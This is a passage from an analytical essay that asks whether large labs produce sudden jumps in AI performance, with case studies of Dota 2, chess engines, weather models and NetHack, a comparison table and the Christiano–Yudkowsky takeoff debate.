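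After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, it won 99.0%. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, some of them more than once. This was a tougher test for hidden weaknesses than AlphaStar's, because people knew they were playing a program and could try again.

#### More computing power, few new methods

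Berner and colleagues credit the result mainly to running existing reinforcement learning methods at very large scale. Five copies of one network, each controlling a hero, played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions. The main run lasted ten months and used up to 1,536 graphics processors for the learning step alone. OpenAI puts the run's training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² operations.

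Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five learned almost entirely without human games. OpenAI instead wrote human knowledge into the rewards, giving points for collecting gold or damaging buildings and deducting them when a hero died. In a small test with a reward only for winning, the program still learned to beat a simple hand-written bot, but much more slowly. The detailed rewards and the rules for buying items probably gave it some of the guidance that AlphaStar got from replays.

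OpenAI changed the network or the game's rules more than 20 times during training, and developed a way to carry the program's skill over from one version to the next. It then trained a fresh copy with the final design. This took two months and a fifth of the original run's computing, and the new copy won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten OG. Most of the original computing therefore went to developing the program and its training while the run continued.

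Extra hardware mainly saved time. In early training, using eight times as many examples in each learning step made progress about 2.5 times as fast. If that held throughout, a team with an eighth of the hardware could have trained the final design in five months instead of two, using about a third as much computing. Berner and colleagues suspect it would have taken longer than five months, because the benefit of using more examples per step seemed to grow as the program improved. A smaller team would also have had to find the design first.

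## Chess, weather forecasting and NetHack as test cases

People remember Go, protein structure and StarCraft because the results surprised them, so a list of such cases probably contains more sudden advances than a fair sample would. Chess, weather forecasting and the game NetHack offer a partial check, because large organisations took up all three but people don't usually count any of them among AI's sudden advances. In chess, IBM won a famous victory, but it produced no visible jump in the long-run rating record. Weather forecasts came to need far less computing power and became somewhat more accurate. In NetHack, hand-written programs won the contest that Facebook organised.

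### Deep Blue

In 1988 Deep Thought, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University, became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the next year. According to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*, IBM hired three of its builders in 1989 to build a machine that would beat him. The table shows their progress, using speeds and results from *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001).

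| Machine | Year | Positions searched per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought | 1988 | About 700,000 | Beat a grandmaster |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

Most of Deep Blue's speed came from chips built only to play chess. Each chip generated moves, scored positions and searched the last few levels of the tree, while ordinary processors handled the levels above. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips, which together could in principle search about a billion positions a second. In the longer searches of the match, it averaged little more than a tenth of that.

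Deep Blue's chips also removed a trade-off that other chess programmers faced. In an ordinary program, evaluating more features of a position takes longer, so the program searches less deeply and may play worse. The chips took the same time to evaluate a position however many features they used, but nobody could add a feature once a chip was made.

After the 1996 defeat, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function. The new version recognised over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. Some new features corrected mistakes from the games against Kasparov, and others came from practice games with Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0.

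### A landmark without a break in the record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since the 1980s by playing them against one another on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) compared the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and nothing unusual in 1997.

One reason is that a list for ordinary computers excludes machines built from custom chips, such as Deep Blue. It searched hundreds of times as many positions per second as the desktop computers of its day, a speed that others would reach only later. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on a desktop computer with two processors. It searched only about a fifteenth as many positions per second as Deep Blue, so better software had made up much of the difference. Measured by when a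 machine first beat the champion, IBM was perhaps nine years ahead of ordinary computers.

IBM was not clearly ahead of the trend for special-purpose machines. Deep Blue searched about 180 times as fast in 1997 as Deep Thought had in 1988, which is seven and a half doublings. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling adds 50 to 70 Elo points, so the extra speed added roughly 375 to 525 points over nine years. The usual gain of 50 points a year comes to 450 over the same period. Deep Blue also had a better evaluation function, but that would have had to add 500 points by itself to put the machine ten years ahead of the trend.

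A match against the champion also makes a small difference in strength look dramatic. Taken at face value, the 1996 result puts Deep Blue about 120 rating points below Kasparov, and the 1997 result puts it about 60 points above him. Six games are far too few to measure this properly, but an improvement of 180 points would be less than four years of ordinary progress, and it was enough to turn a clear defeat into a victory that made headlines worldwide. Any steadily improving program will pass the champion at some point, and the year it does will look special even if the program improves no faster than before.

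The largest jump in the Swedish list came in 2008, when the top rating was four years ahead of trend. This was partly because the testers moved some programs from a 1.2-gigahertz computer to a 2.4-gigahertz one with four processor cores, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. A much stronger version of the leading program, Rybka, also appeared at that time. Other rating lists, whose testers had not changed computers, recorded a large gain that year too, so at least some of the gain came from better software. One programmer, Vasik Rajlich, did most of the work on Rybka, and no large laboratory was involved.

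### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind entered chess in December 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned by self-play like DeepMind's Go programs. It played Stockfish, a free program that volunteers had been improving for almost a decade. In the 100 games reported in DeepMind's first paper on AlphaZero, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

AlphaZero's win over Stockfish was less crushing than it looked. It scored 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. Because the version of Stockfish was a year old, AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend. Chess programmers also complained that Stockfish had too little memory for its number of processors, and that DeepMind had forced it to spend exactly one minute on every move, although it was designed to save time for difficult positions.

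DeepMind answered most of these complaints a year later with a match of 1,000 games under normal time limits. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Elo ratings may understate AlphaZero's superiority, because most games between very strong chess programs end in draws. Still, the same method put DeepMind more than a decade ahead of the rating trend in Go but only about a year ahead in chess, where volunteers and companies had been tuning programs on ordinary computers for decades.

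AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second against 70 million in their first match, and made up for this by judging each position much better. Training took only nine hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the games, far more computing power than the Stockfish volunteers could use at once. Volunteers could still spread the work over thousands of home computers and a longer time. This is how they trained Leela Chess Zero, a public imitation of AlphaZero that won the leading computer chess championship in 2019.

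The method that most changed ordinary chess programs came from Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer who in 2018 designed a small neural network for shogi that could run quickly on a normal processor. Most of the network's computation is in its first layer, which takes in the position of every piece. One move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so the program can adjust the previous result instead of recalculating it from the start. Stockfish could therefore use this kind of network to score positions more accurately while keeping its fast search.

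Stockfish adopted Nasu's design in August 2020 and gained about 100 points, or another two years of normal progress. Its network learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. By 2023 the developers had removed the old hand-written evaluation. Neural networks did improve chess engines, but each step was equivalent to a year or two of normal progress.

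### Weather forecasting before 2022

Weather forecasting had almost all the resources that computer Go lacked. Governments had funded it for decades, thousands of scientists worked on it, and weather services owned some of the world's fastest computers. But until 2022, AI laboratories showed little interest in forecasts beyond the next few hours.

The standard forecasting method divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one short time step after another. A separate calculation first combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft into an estimate of the present weather, called the analysis. Meteorologists usually say that forecasts improve by about one day per decade, meaning that a five-day forecast today is about as accurate as a four-day forecast was ten years ago.

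The leading forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), funded by 23 member states. Its main single forecast, HRES, covered ten days and took about an hour to compute. Forecasters could improve it with finer grids, faster computers and better equations, but had no direct way to train it on the centre's huge archive of past weather.

### Three companies in one year

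The centre had published a consistent hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather going back decades, which gave AI researchers millions of free examples for training neural networks. Over ten months, three companies released global models trained on it.

| Model | Developer | Date | Compared with HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | Nvidia and academic partners | February 2022 | Close on some variables |
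| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | November 2022 | More accurate, by Huawei's account |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | December 2022 | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| AIFS | ECMWF | In operation from February 2025 | More accurate on many measures |

FourCastNet's main attraction was speed, since it could produce a week's forecast in under two seconds. All such models forecast a few hours ahead and feed the result back in as the starting point for the next step, so small errors accumulate. To limit this, Huawei then trained four networks, for steps of one, three, six and 24 hours, and used the longest steps it could. A ten-day forecast therefore needs ten passes instead of 40 or more.

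*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. The network takes in the current weather and the weather six hours earlier at about a million points on the globe. For each point it predicts 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. Inside the network, these points are connected to a mesh that covers the globe at seven levels of detail, from 12 points at the coarsest to about 41,000 at the finest. The long connections let information cross an ocean in a few processing steps, and the short ones carry local detail.

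DeepMind trained GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017. The network first learned to predict one step ahead, then up to 12 steps, or three days, from its own earlier predictions, so it learned to limit the errors that build up. Training took four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, or about 900 chip-days. That is roughly a twentieth of what DeepMind used for AlphaStar, though GraphCast's chips were newer. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, was one of the 18 people on the GraphCast paper.

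### How much better?

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, above most of the weather, where DeepMind had given errors the least weight in training. Excluding the two highest levels, GraphCast was more accurate on 99.7% of the combinations. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones significantly better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead.

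GraphCast's closest AI rival was Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which had come out only a month earlier. GraphCast beat it on 99.2% of the 252 measures that Huawei had published. Lam and colleagues were more cautious than Huawei about what the earlier models had achieved, and wrote that those models were beginning to approach the European centre's accuracy on a handful of variables.

Part of GraphCast's advantage came from hedging. Suppose a storm will reach a city at either noon or six in the evening. A forecast that shows a weak storm at both times will usually have a smaller average squared error than one that picks a single time and may be wrong. GraphCast learned to blur its longer-range forecasts because its training rewarded small squared errors. The physical equations behind HRES produce sharp storms. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both sets of forecasts, each by the amount that gave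 it the lowest error. GraphCast still did better on 88% of the measures, so blurring explains little of its lead on this test. Blurring does make GraphCast's forecasts less useful to someone who needs to know how violent a storm could become.

On the usual headline measure, which tracks the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up, GraphCast's errors were 7% to 14% smaller than those of HRES. Turning this into years takes an assumption about how fast forecast errors grow. Around three to five days ahead, they roughly double every two days, so:

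days gained = 2 × log₂(old error ÷ new error)

A 7% reduction in error adds about five hours of lead time, and a 14% reduction adds about ten. At a rate of one day of lead time per decade, GraphCast made two to four years of progress. Errors grow more slowly towards the end of a ten-day forecast, so the same percentage reduction adds more time there. If errors grew by 15% a day, a 10% reduction would add 18 hours, equivalent to seven and a half years of progress.

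The jump is smaller than these figures for years of progress, because the headline comparison used the weather of 2018 and the version of HRES running that year, more than four years before GraphCast appeared. Subtracting those years leaves a jump of about zero at the shorter range and three years at the longer one. This somewhat understates the jump, because HRES improves partly through better estimates of the present weather, which GraphCast also uses as its starting point. A GraphCast forecast made in 2022 would have started from better estimates than the ones in the test. A fair estimate of the jump is probably between zero and seven years, too short to count as moderate.

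The result is very different when measured by cost. GraphCast needed less than a minute on one chip for a ten-day forecast, while HRES took about an hour on a supercomputer. The comparison is not exact, because HRES used a finer grid, with points about 0.1 degrees apart instead of 0.25. ECMWF later estimated that its own AI model cut energy use about a thousandfold. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a thousandfold saving is worth 20 years. The saving applies only to producing the forecast. Weather services still have to pay for the satellites and the analysis, and the training examples came from decades of work with physical models.

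### ECMWF's own model

ECMWF was better placed to catch up than the established groups in Go and protein structure had been, because it owned the data, the supercomputers and the test everyone wanted to win. It released an early version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in October 2023 and added it to its regular forecast service in February 2025, alongside the physical model. At launch, it reported gains of up to 20% over the physical model, including for cyclone tracks. That July, it released a version that produces a range of possible forecasts.

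By late 2026 ECMWF was extending its AI forecasts beyond ordinary weather. *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts waves, sea ice and the surface ocean together with the atmosphere. An experimental service forecasts dust, smoke and reactive gases ten days ahead (Snell, *ECMWF introduces AIFS-COMPO, a new AI system for atmospheric composition forecasting*, 2026). Another experimental model forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

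AI forecasts still start from the analysis, an estimate of the current weather that physical models help to produce. The most ambitious project would remove this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a network that predicts the weather directly from instrument readings. The centre began running it in real time in November. If the network became as accurate as the existing system, forecasts would no longer need a physical model at any stage.

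### NetHack

NetHack is a free computer game from 1987 that people play in a text window. The player explores about 50 dungeon levels, fetches an amulet from the bottom and carries it back up to offer to a god. Players call winning "ascending". The dungeon is different in every game, hundreds of kinds of monster and object interact in unexpected ways, and a character who dies is gone for good. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of actions. Most people never win, even with the extensive guides players have written.

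Before any large company took an interest in NetHack, hobbyists had written programs to play it. *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on building NetHack programs, names BotHack as the first bot to win, mostly by exploiting a weakness that the game's developers have since fixed. Another bot won in 2019 by working out the game's random numbers in advance.

Facebook released the NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game fast enough for reinforcement learning, in 2020. The following year it ran a contest, which DeepMind helped sponsor, with $20,000 in prizes. Facebook built the test and supplied a neural network as a starting point, but unlike DeepMind in Go, it did not put a large team to work on winning. NetHack is therefore weaker evidence than chess or weather forecasting about what a large lab achieves by taking up a neglected problem.

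#### The 2021 contest

The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge attracted 483 registrations and 631 submissions over 144 days. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural network category, and its best single game scored about five times as much.

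Even that neural entry relied heavily on hand-written rules. It used a network only for fighting, while ordinary code chose when to eat, explore or pick things up. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the gap between hand-written and neural programs at a factor of more than four, perhaps because they left out such mixtures. The best purely neural entry came from Kakao Brain, the AI laboratory of a large South Korean internet company. The laboratory trained each of its networks for ten billion steps on a cluster with 16 graphics processors, but its entry still finished well behind AutoAscend.

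AutoAscend's developers divided the game into strategies, such as exploring a level, fighting or healing in an emergency, with rules for when one should interrupt another. The rules for food alone improved the bot's play significantly. Its character ate fresh corpses while it could, then its stored rations, and prayed only when it was about to faint from hunger. A programmer can write such rules in an afternoon after reading the players' guides. A network that learned by trial and error had no easy way to use those guides, and its character might starve thousands of actions after the decision that caused it.

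No program played well by human standards. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was only a little above a beginner's, while winning human games average almost 7 million. The contest required programs to play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist, and ranked the programs by median score if none won the game. Some teams therefore kept weak characters on the safer upper levels, where they tended to run out of food. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, but none came close to winning.

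Facebook's release did speed up research with neural networks. The best neural entry in the contest scored nearly five times as much as the company's 2020 baseline. Piterbarg and colleagues then trained networks on games that AutoAscend had played. This raised the best median score for purely neural programs by 127% when the networks learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when they could also practise. They found that larger networks and more data would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

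#### Language models and the first wins

Large language models had the guides in their training data, but at first this did not help them much. BALROG, a set of games for testing such models, scores a program's progress in NetHack by the percentage of human players who went on to win after getting as far. Progress is measured by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level reached (*PRO-LONG*, 2026). When BALROG appeared in late 2024, the best model scored about 1.5% (The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*).

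Less than two years later, on 21 September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won NetHack after 37,140 turns, as Kenny (2026) recounts in *An LLM Beat NetHack*. In January Kenny, a programmer, had written software by hand to connect various models to the game, and all of them struggled. This time he let the model write that software, including the tools for keeping notes and handling tedious tasks. GPT-6 Astra came close on its first attempt and won on its third. It could also consult the game's source code during play, as many determined human players do.

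GPT-6 Astra won only one of three attempts, too few to show how often it would succeed, and it played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters. Its win isn't directly comparable with AutoAscend's median score, which covers every type of character. But no program in the 2021 contest came near a win with any character, so the best result has improved greatly in five years.

Nobody can say how many years early OpenAI's NetHack win was, because there is no consistent record to compare it with. The contest used game scores, BALROG uses estimated chances of winning, and the hobbyists' early wins exploited flaws that no longer exist. The win also does not fit the pattern of a laboratory taking up an old problem, because OpenAI had no dedicated NetHack project behind it. It came from general progress in language models, after six years in which specialised networks had not won the game.

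A small software-testing company has since come closer to solving the game. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that their company's tool, Antithesis, finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for almost 80% of starting positions, with any type of character. Antithesis normally looks for bugs by exploring huge numbers of paths through a program. It can return to an earlier point in the same game and try something else, so it isn't bound by the permanent death that makes NetHack so hard for everyone else. Ryan had been working on the problem since 2020, and the recent progress came after AI agents began helping to write the instructions that guide the search.

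## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases so far range from a poker program by two people to a StarCraft paper with 42 authors, and from no clear gain to a lead of 12 to 14 years over the trend. The table compares the main results, with an asterisk marking any cell based on a guess. Most team sizes are the number of authors on the main paper, which includes advisers but not support staff. Training compute is in units of 10²⁰ operations, and every figure without an asterisk comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models.

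| Case | Maker | Team | Earlier rate of progress | Gain in years | Training compute | Start to result | Nearest rival | Time until others matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaGo, 2016 | DeepMind | 15–20 | 200 Elo points a year | 8 | 19 | 2 years* | Zen, 2–3 ranks behind | 1–2 years* |
| Go: AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | DeepMind | 17 | 200 Elo points a year | 12–14 | 6.5 | 3–4 years* | Tencent's Fine Art | 1–2 years* |
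| Proteins: AlphaFold, 2018 | DeepMind | 10 | 5–10.5 GDT_TS points per contest* | 1.6–5.6* | 1.0 | 2 years | Zhang's group | 2 years |
| Proteins: AlphaFold 2, 2020 | DeepMind | 34 | 5–10.5 GDT_TS points per contest* | 3.4–9.2* | 30 | 4 years | Baker's group | 2 years |
| Limit poker: Cepheus, 2015 | University of Alberta | 4 | Exploitability halved every 20 months | 2–6 | 0.4–3* | Over 10 years* | None known | Game essentially solved |
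| No-limit poker: Libratus, 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | 2 | No series | Unknown | 5.5 | Over 10 years | DeepStack | Unknown |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | DeepMind | 42 | No series | Over 3* | 1,100 | 3 years | Tencent's TStarBots | Not clearly matched by 2026 |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2019 | OpenAI | 25* | No series | Unknown | 670 | 2–3 years* | None known | Unknown |
| Stratego: DeepNash, 2022 | DeepMind | 34 | No series | Unknown | No figure | Unknown | Amateur-level programs | 3 years |
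| Chess: Deep Blue, 1997 | IBM | 6* | 50 Elo points a year | None clear | No figure | 8 years | Desktop programs | Up to 9 years |
| Chess: AlphaZero, 2017 | DeepMind | 13 | 50 Elo points a year | 1 | 1.1 | Unknown | Stockfish, 50–100 points behind | 1–2 years* |
| Weather: GraphCast, 2022 | DeepMind | 18 | One day of lead time a decade | 0–7 | 210 | Unknown | Huawei's Pangu-Weather | 2 years* |
| NetHack: AutoAscend, 2021 | Contest entrants | A few* | No series | Unknown | None (hand-written) | 5 months* | Other hand-written bots | 5 years* |

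The final column varies least. When others seriously tried to match a result, they usually succeeded within about three years, regardless of who had produced it or how much it had cost. Deep Blue, with its custom chips, is the main exception.

### What the compute figures leave out

Using one database makes the compute figures easier to compare, but they are still rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 90% ranges of a factor of three either way for the best-documented models, ten for others and 31 for the most speculative. For example, dividing Epoch AI's figures by the reported processor time implies about ten billion operations a second per core for the poker program Libratus and 1.5 billion for its successor, Pluribus. Cepheus has no figure of its own, so its range in the table comes from applying those two speeds to its 900 core-years.

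Ranking AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Libratus by training compute would be unwise. But AlphaStar's estimated training compute is 1,100 times AlphaFold's, a difference too large for estimation errors to explain.

Self-play causes a bigger problem, because Epoch AI allows compute to be estimated from the updates to a network's weights, which can leave out the games a program plays to generate training examples. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced about 5.8 billion positions, and evaluating one took about 34 billion operations. Learning from a position takes roughly three times as much computing as evaluating it, so learning once from every position would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the 6.5 × 10²⁰ in the table. Playing the games took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

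Older estimates seem to have included the self-play games. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) put both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ operations, at least 150 times the figure Epoch AI now gives for AlphaGo Zero. Libratus trained almost entirely by playing hands against itself, so its figure has to include those hands. Once its games are counted, AlphaGo Zero used more than 500 times as much computing as Libratus, although the table lists similar figures for the two.

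The figures also mostly leave out failed designs. OpenAI Five is an exception, because OpenAI kept changing the program during one long run. Epoch AI lists that run at 670 units and OpenAI's later run with the finished design at 130. The smaller number is fairer to compare with the other programs' figures, which usually cover only a final run.

### Compute, design and public ideas

Extra computing power does not explain the jumps, at least where there is an earlier trend to measure against, because the biggest training runs did not produce the biggest gains. GraphCast used seven times as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and gained less, or at best about as much. Nearly the same method gained far more in Go than in chess. The two largest runs, for StarCraft II and Dota 2, can't be included in this comparison because neither game had a record of earlier progress.

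AlphaGo is the best case for a link between extra compute and early progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) studied 123 notable AI systems and found that training compute had been doubling about every six months since 2010. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, companies trained some systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as that trend implied. At the usual pace, that increase would have taken three to five years, so AlphaGo's training run was early by that much. Its playing strength was about eight years early.

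The resemblance may be a coincidence. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say the data allow other readings. They also found no consistent trend among game-playing systems. They excluded some poker systems as outliers because those systems used so little compute. In 2019, AlphaStar used more than 1.6 million times as much training compute as Pluribus, which had come out three months earlier.

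Compute accounted for most of the gain in Dota 2, where OpenAI mainly ran existing methods at a very large scale, and in Deep Blue, if one counts the speed of its chips during play. But labs could not always buy progress this way. According to OpenAI's analysis of training runs, large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 graphics processors, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Larger batches of examples, faster connections between chips, and methods such as AlphaGo Zero's, in which the network learns from search, later raised the limit. A rich laboratory that took up Dota 2 in 2014 would probably have struggled to use 1,536 processors.

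AlphaStar is harder to classify. It used the most compute of any system in the table, but in DeepMind's smaller tests human replays raised its rating far more than any other component. Nobody has published a full-scale version trained without replays, or a version that used replays and much less compute but plays as well. That much compute was probably necessary but clearly not enough on its own.

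New designs explain most of the gain in AlphaFold 2, AlphaGo Zero and no-limit poker. Libratus lost to an older program until it could solve parts of the game during play. AlphaFold 2 used about 30 times as much training compute as its predecessor, but Baker's group soon came close to its accuracy with far less hardware. Attention, one of AlphaFold 2's main ingredients, became prominent through a 2017 language model that took about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, or a four-hundredth of AlphaFold 2's total. In limit poker, the Alberta group needed both a better algorithm and a very large calculation.

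In Go, better designs later removed the need for much of the compute. Epoch AI puts KataGo's training at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a twenty-eighth of AlphaGo Zero's. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that learned without human games and without any search during training. It reached roughly AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics processors. That is about 1,060 processor-days, compared with the 1,450 DeepMind used to train AlphaGo's networks, but the comparison overstates the savings because chips had improved for a decade. Neither program shows that a small team could have done this in 2016, because both drew on what the field had learned since.

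The main ideas behind AlphaGo, the first AlphaFold and GraphCast were already public. DeepMind itself had published the combination of a move-predicting network and tree search, which accounts for about 40% of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. In protein structure, Xu's group was predicting distances at the same time as DeepMind. The final training run was also affordable. Epoch AI lists trRosetta, a 2019 structure-prediction program from four universities including Baker's, at a little over a third of the first AlphaFold's compute. In weather forecasting, GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather with about half as much training compute, but that compute gap is well within the margin of error, so design probably explains the difference between them. A free dataset and published methods made both possible.

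DeepMind's lead lasted about as long with the first AlphaFold, whose ideas were mostly public already, as with AlphaFold 2, whose design was new. Rivals took about two years to match each. This may be because DeepMind published the new design, so rivals did not have to work it out themselves.

### Four conditions for a problem to be ready

Four conditions recur among the successes: an agreed score, a simulator or a large clean dataset, recent academic ideas that worked, and an entrant willing to spend money without a planned product. Anyone who makes such a list after seeing the results will find that it fits well, so the awkward cases are more informative than the easy ones.

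An agreed score helped most in protein structure prediction, where contest results showed newcomers which recent methods worked. StarCraft is a weaker example, because no shared rating covered both bots and professional players. DeepMind instead played versions of its program against each other. A laboratory may only need a quick, reliable way to tell which of two versions is better, and a public ranking is one of several ways to do that.

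The comparison between proteins and RNA is the strongest evidence that data matter. Both appear in the same contest, and many of the same groups apply similar neural networks to both. The main known difference is that very few RNA structures have been measured, and neural networks still do no better than older methods on RNA. RNA could be harder for other reasons, but no other pair of cases is as similar in other respects. NetHack is strong evidence against the condition, since it had a fast simulator and neural networks still lost to hand-written rules.

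Protein structure had the clearest recent academic progress before a large lab took it up. The precision of contact predictions more than doubled between 2012 and 2016, so the field already had a working method that was still improving when DeepMind entered its first protein contest. Dota 2 fits this pattern poorly, because researchers had done almost nothing on games of its kind and OpenAI relied on general methods developed for other problems. Counting those methods as recent progress would make almost any problem fit the pattern.

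The willingness to spend money without planning a product also mattered most for proteins. Drug companies, which did have products in mind, had stayed out. The sums were modest for a large company. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the hardware behind the largest training runs cost a few million dollars to buy, and noted that companies could also borrow chips from the much larger fleets that ran their products. Poker fits this condition less well, because universities succeeded there without a wealthy newcomer.

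#### Why NetHack stayed hard

NetHack met two of the four conditions because it had an agreed score and, from 2020, a simulator built for machine learning. One can still defend the conditions by arguing that the other two were missing, since Facebook had only organised a contest and neural networks had not yet played the game well.

This defence is a little too convenient. Before the 2021 contest, someone could have cited StarCraft II and Dota 2 as proof that reinforcement learning was ready for long, complicated games. If a network had won, it would now look as if the recent ideas behind those results had made the win possible.

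A stricter test would be whether a new method had already raised the best score on the same problem. Go passes, because networks were improving programs by the end of 2014. Protein structure passes because of the contact predictions. Weather forecasting passes more narrowly, because FourCastNet had come close to the standard forecast on some variables before GraphCast appeared. Two hard cases fail, NetHack and five-a-side Dota 2 at the time OpenAI took it up. That is the right result for NetHack but the wrong one for Dota 2.

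NetHack's score and simulator were also poorly suited to training. In Go, even two programs playing at random produce a winner and a loser, so a program can learn from every game, and self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched. A beginner at NetHack practically never wins, so a program has to learn from points along the way. The contest score could distinguish between programs, but it was a poor measure of progress toward finishing the game, since a weak character could sometimes score better by staying near the surface.

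An evenly matched opponent is not always enough, as AlphaStar's dependence on human replays suggests. The second condition should probably be narrowed to require a steady supply of examples somewhat better than the program's own play. Human replays provided these in StarCraft II, and tree search did in AlphaGo Zero. NetHack's simulator provided unlimited games, but nearly all of them were poor examples.

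Chess, by contrast, met all four conditions in 2017 about as well as any problem in the table, yet AlphaZero came out only a year ahead of the trend. The conditions may help predict whether a newcomer will succeed, but they are a poor guide to the size of its lead, which may depend more on how much effort others have already made.

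## Whether neglect explains the jumps

If a newcomer's lead depends on how much effort others have already made, performance should jump when a large lab takes up a neglected problem, but not when it takes up a popular one. Paul Christiano argued this in his 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and concluded that AlphaGo is no reason to expect similar jumps in more important areas of AI. Yudkowsky, who had been predicting very sudden progress in AI since at least 2008, thought AlphaGo supported his view.

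### Christiano's argument

Christiano gave part of the argument in a conversation that Yudkowsky and Christiano held on 14 September 2021. He added to it a week later in a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky about forecasting AI. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. It is easier to improve something people have spent little money on than something they have spent a lot on.
2. People had invested extremely little in making computers better at Go.
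3. A large, well-funded team could therefore make a lot of progress at Go quickly.
4. When many people care about a result, they spend heavily on it and take the easy gains early.
5. Jumps therefore become rarer as a technology becomes more important.

Diminishing returns would explain why a program can improve sharply when little has been spent on the problem before. Suppose a program's strength rises by the same amount each time total spending on the problem doubles. If hobbyists have spent $1 million and a company adds $15 million, the total doubles four times. If others have spent $150 million, the same $15 million raises the total by only about a seventh of a doubling, and the gain is about 29 times smaller.

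Christiano did not commit to a formula like this, but he thought most reasonable ones would have been roughly right. He said that predicting AlphaGo Zero would have required knowing how playing strength depends on research spending, as the work moved from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. On this view, Go strength rose with spending much as it always had, but spending increased all at once.

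The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump can only happen if someone who ought to care about profit has spent years ignoring an obvious way to increase it.

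Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that much of their disagreement was about whether advanced AI will be more like an innovation or an industry. An innovation can appear suddenly because few people are working on it. Christiano argued that innovations rarely have a big effect when they first appear. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it was important, and improving it turned flying into an industry. He thought its lack of early importance was closely related to why so few people had been working on it. He said deep learning was already a typical industry, growing fast and becoming more predictable, and that new ideas were increasingly worth no more than a modest increase in model size.

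The atomic bomb was the most extreme historical case he could accept as a comparison. Building it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that by his rough estimate accounted for 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more for the bomb to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

Christiano claimed that jumps in important fields are rare but possible. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff at about one in three. He meant a takeoff in which the world economy doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years.

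### Yudkowsky's reply

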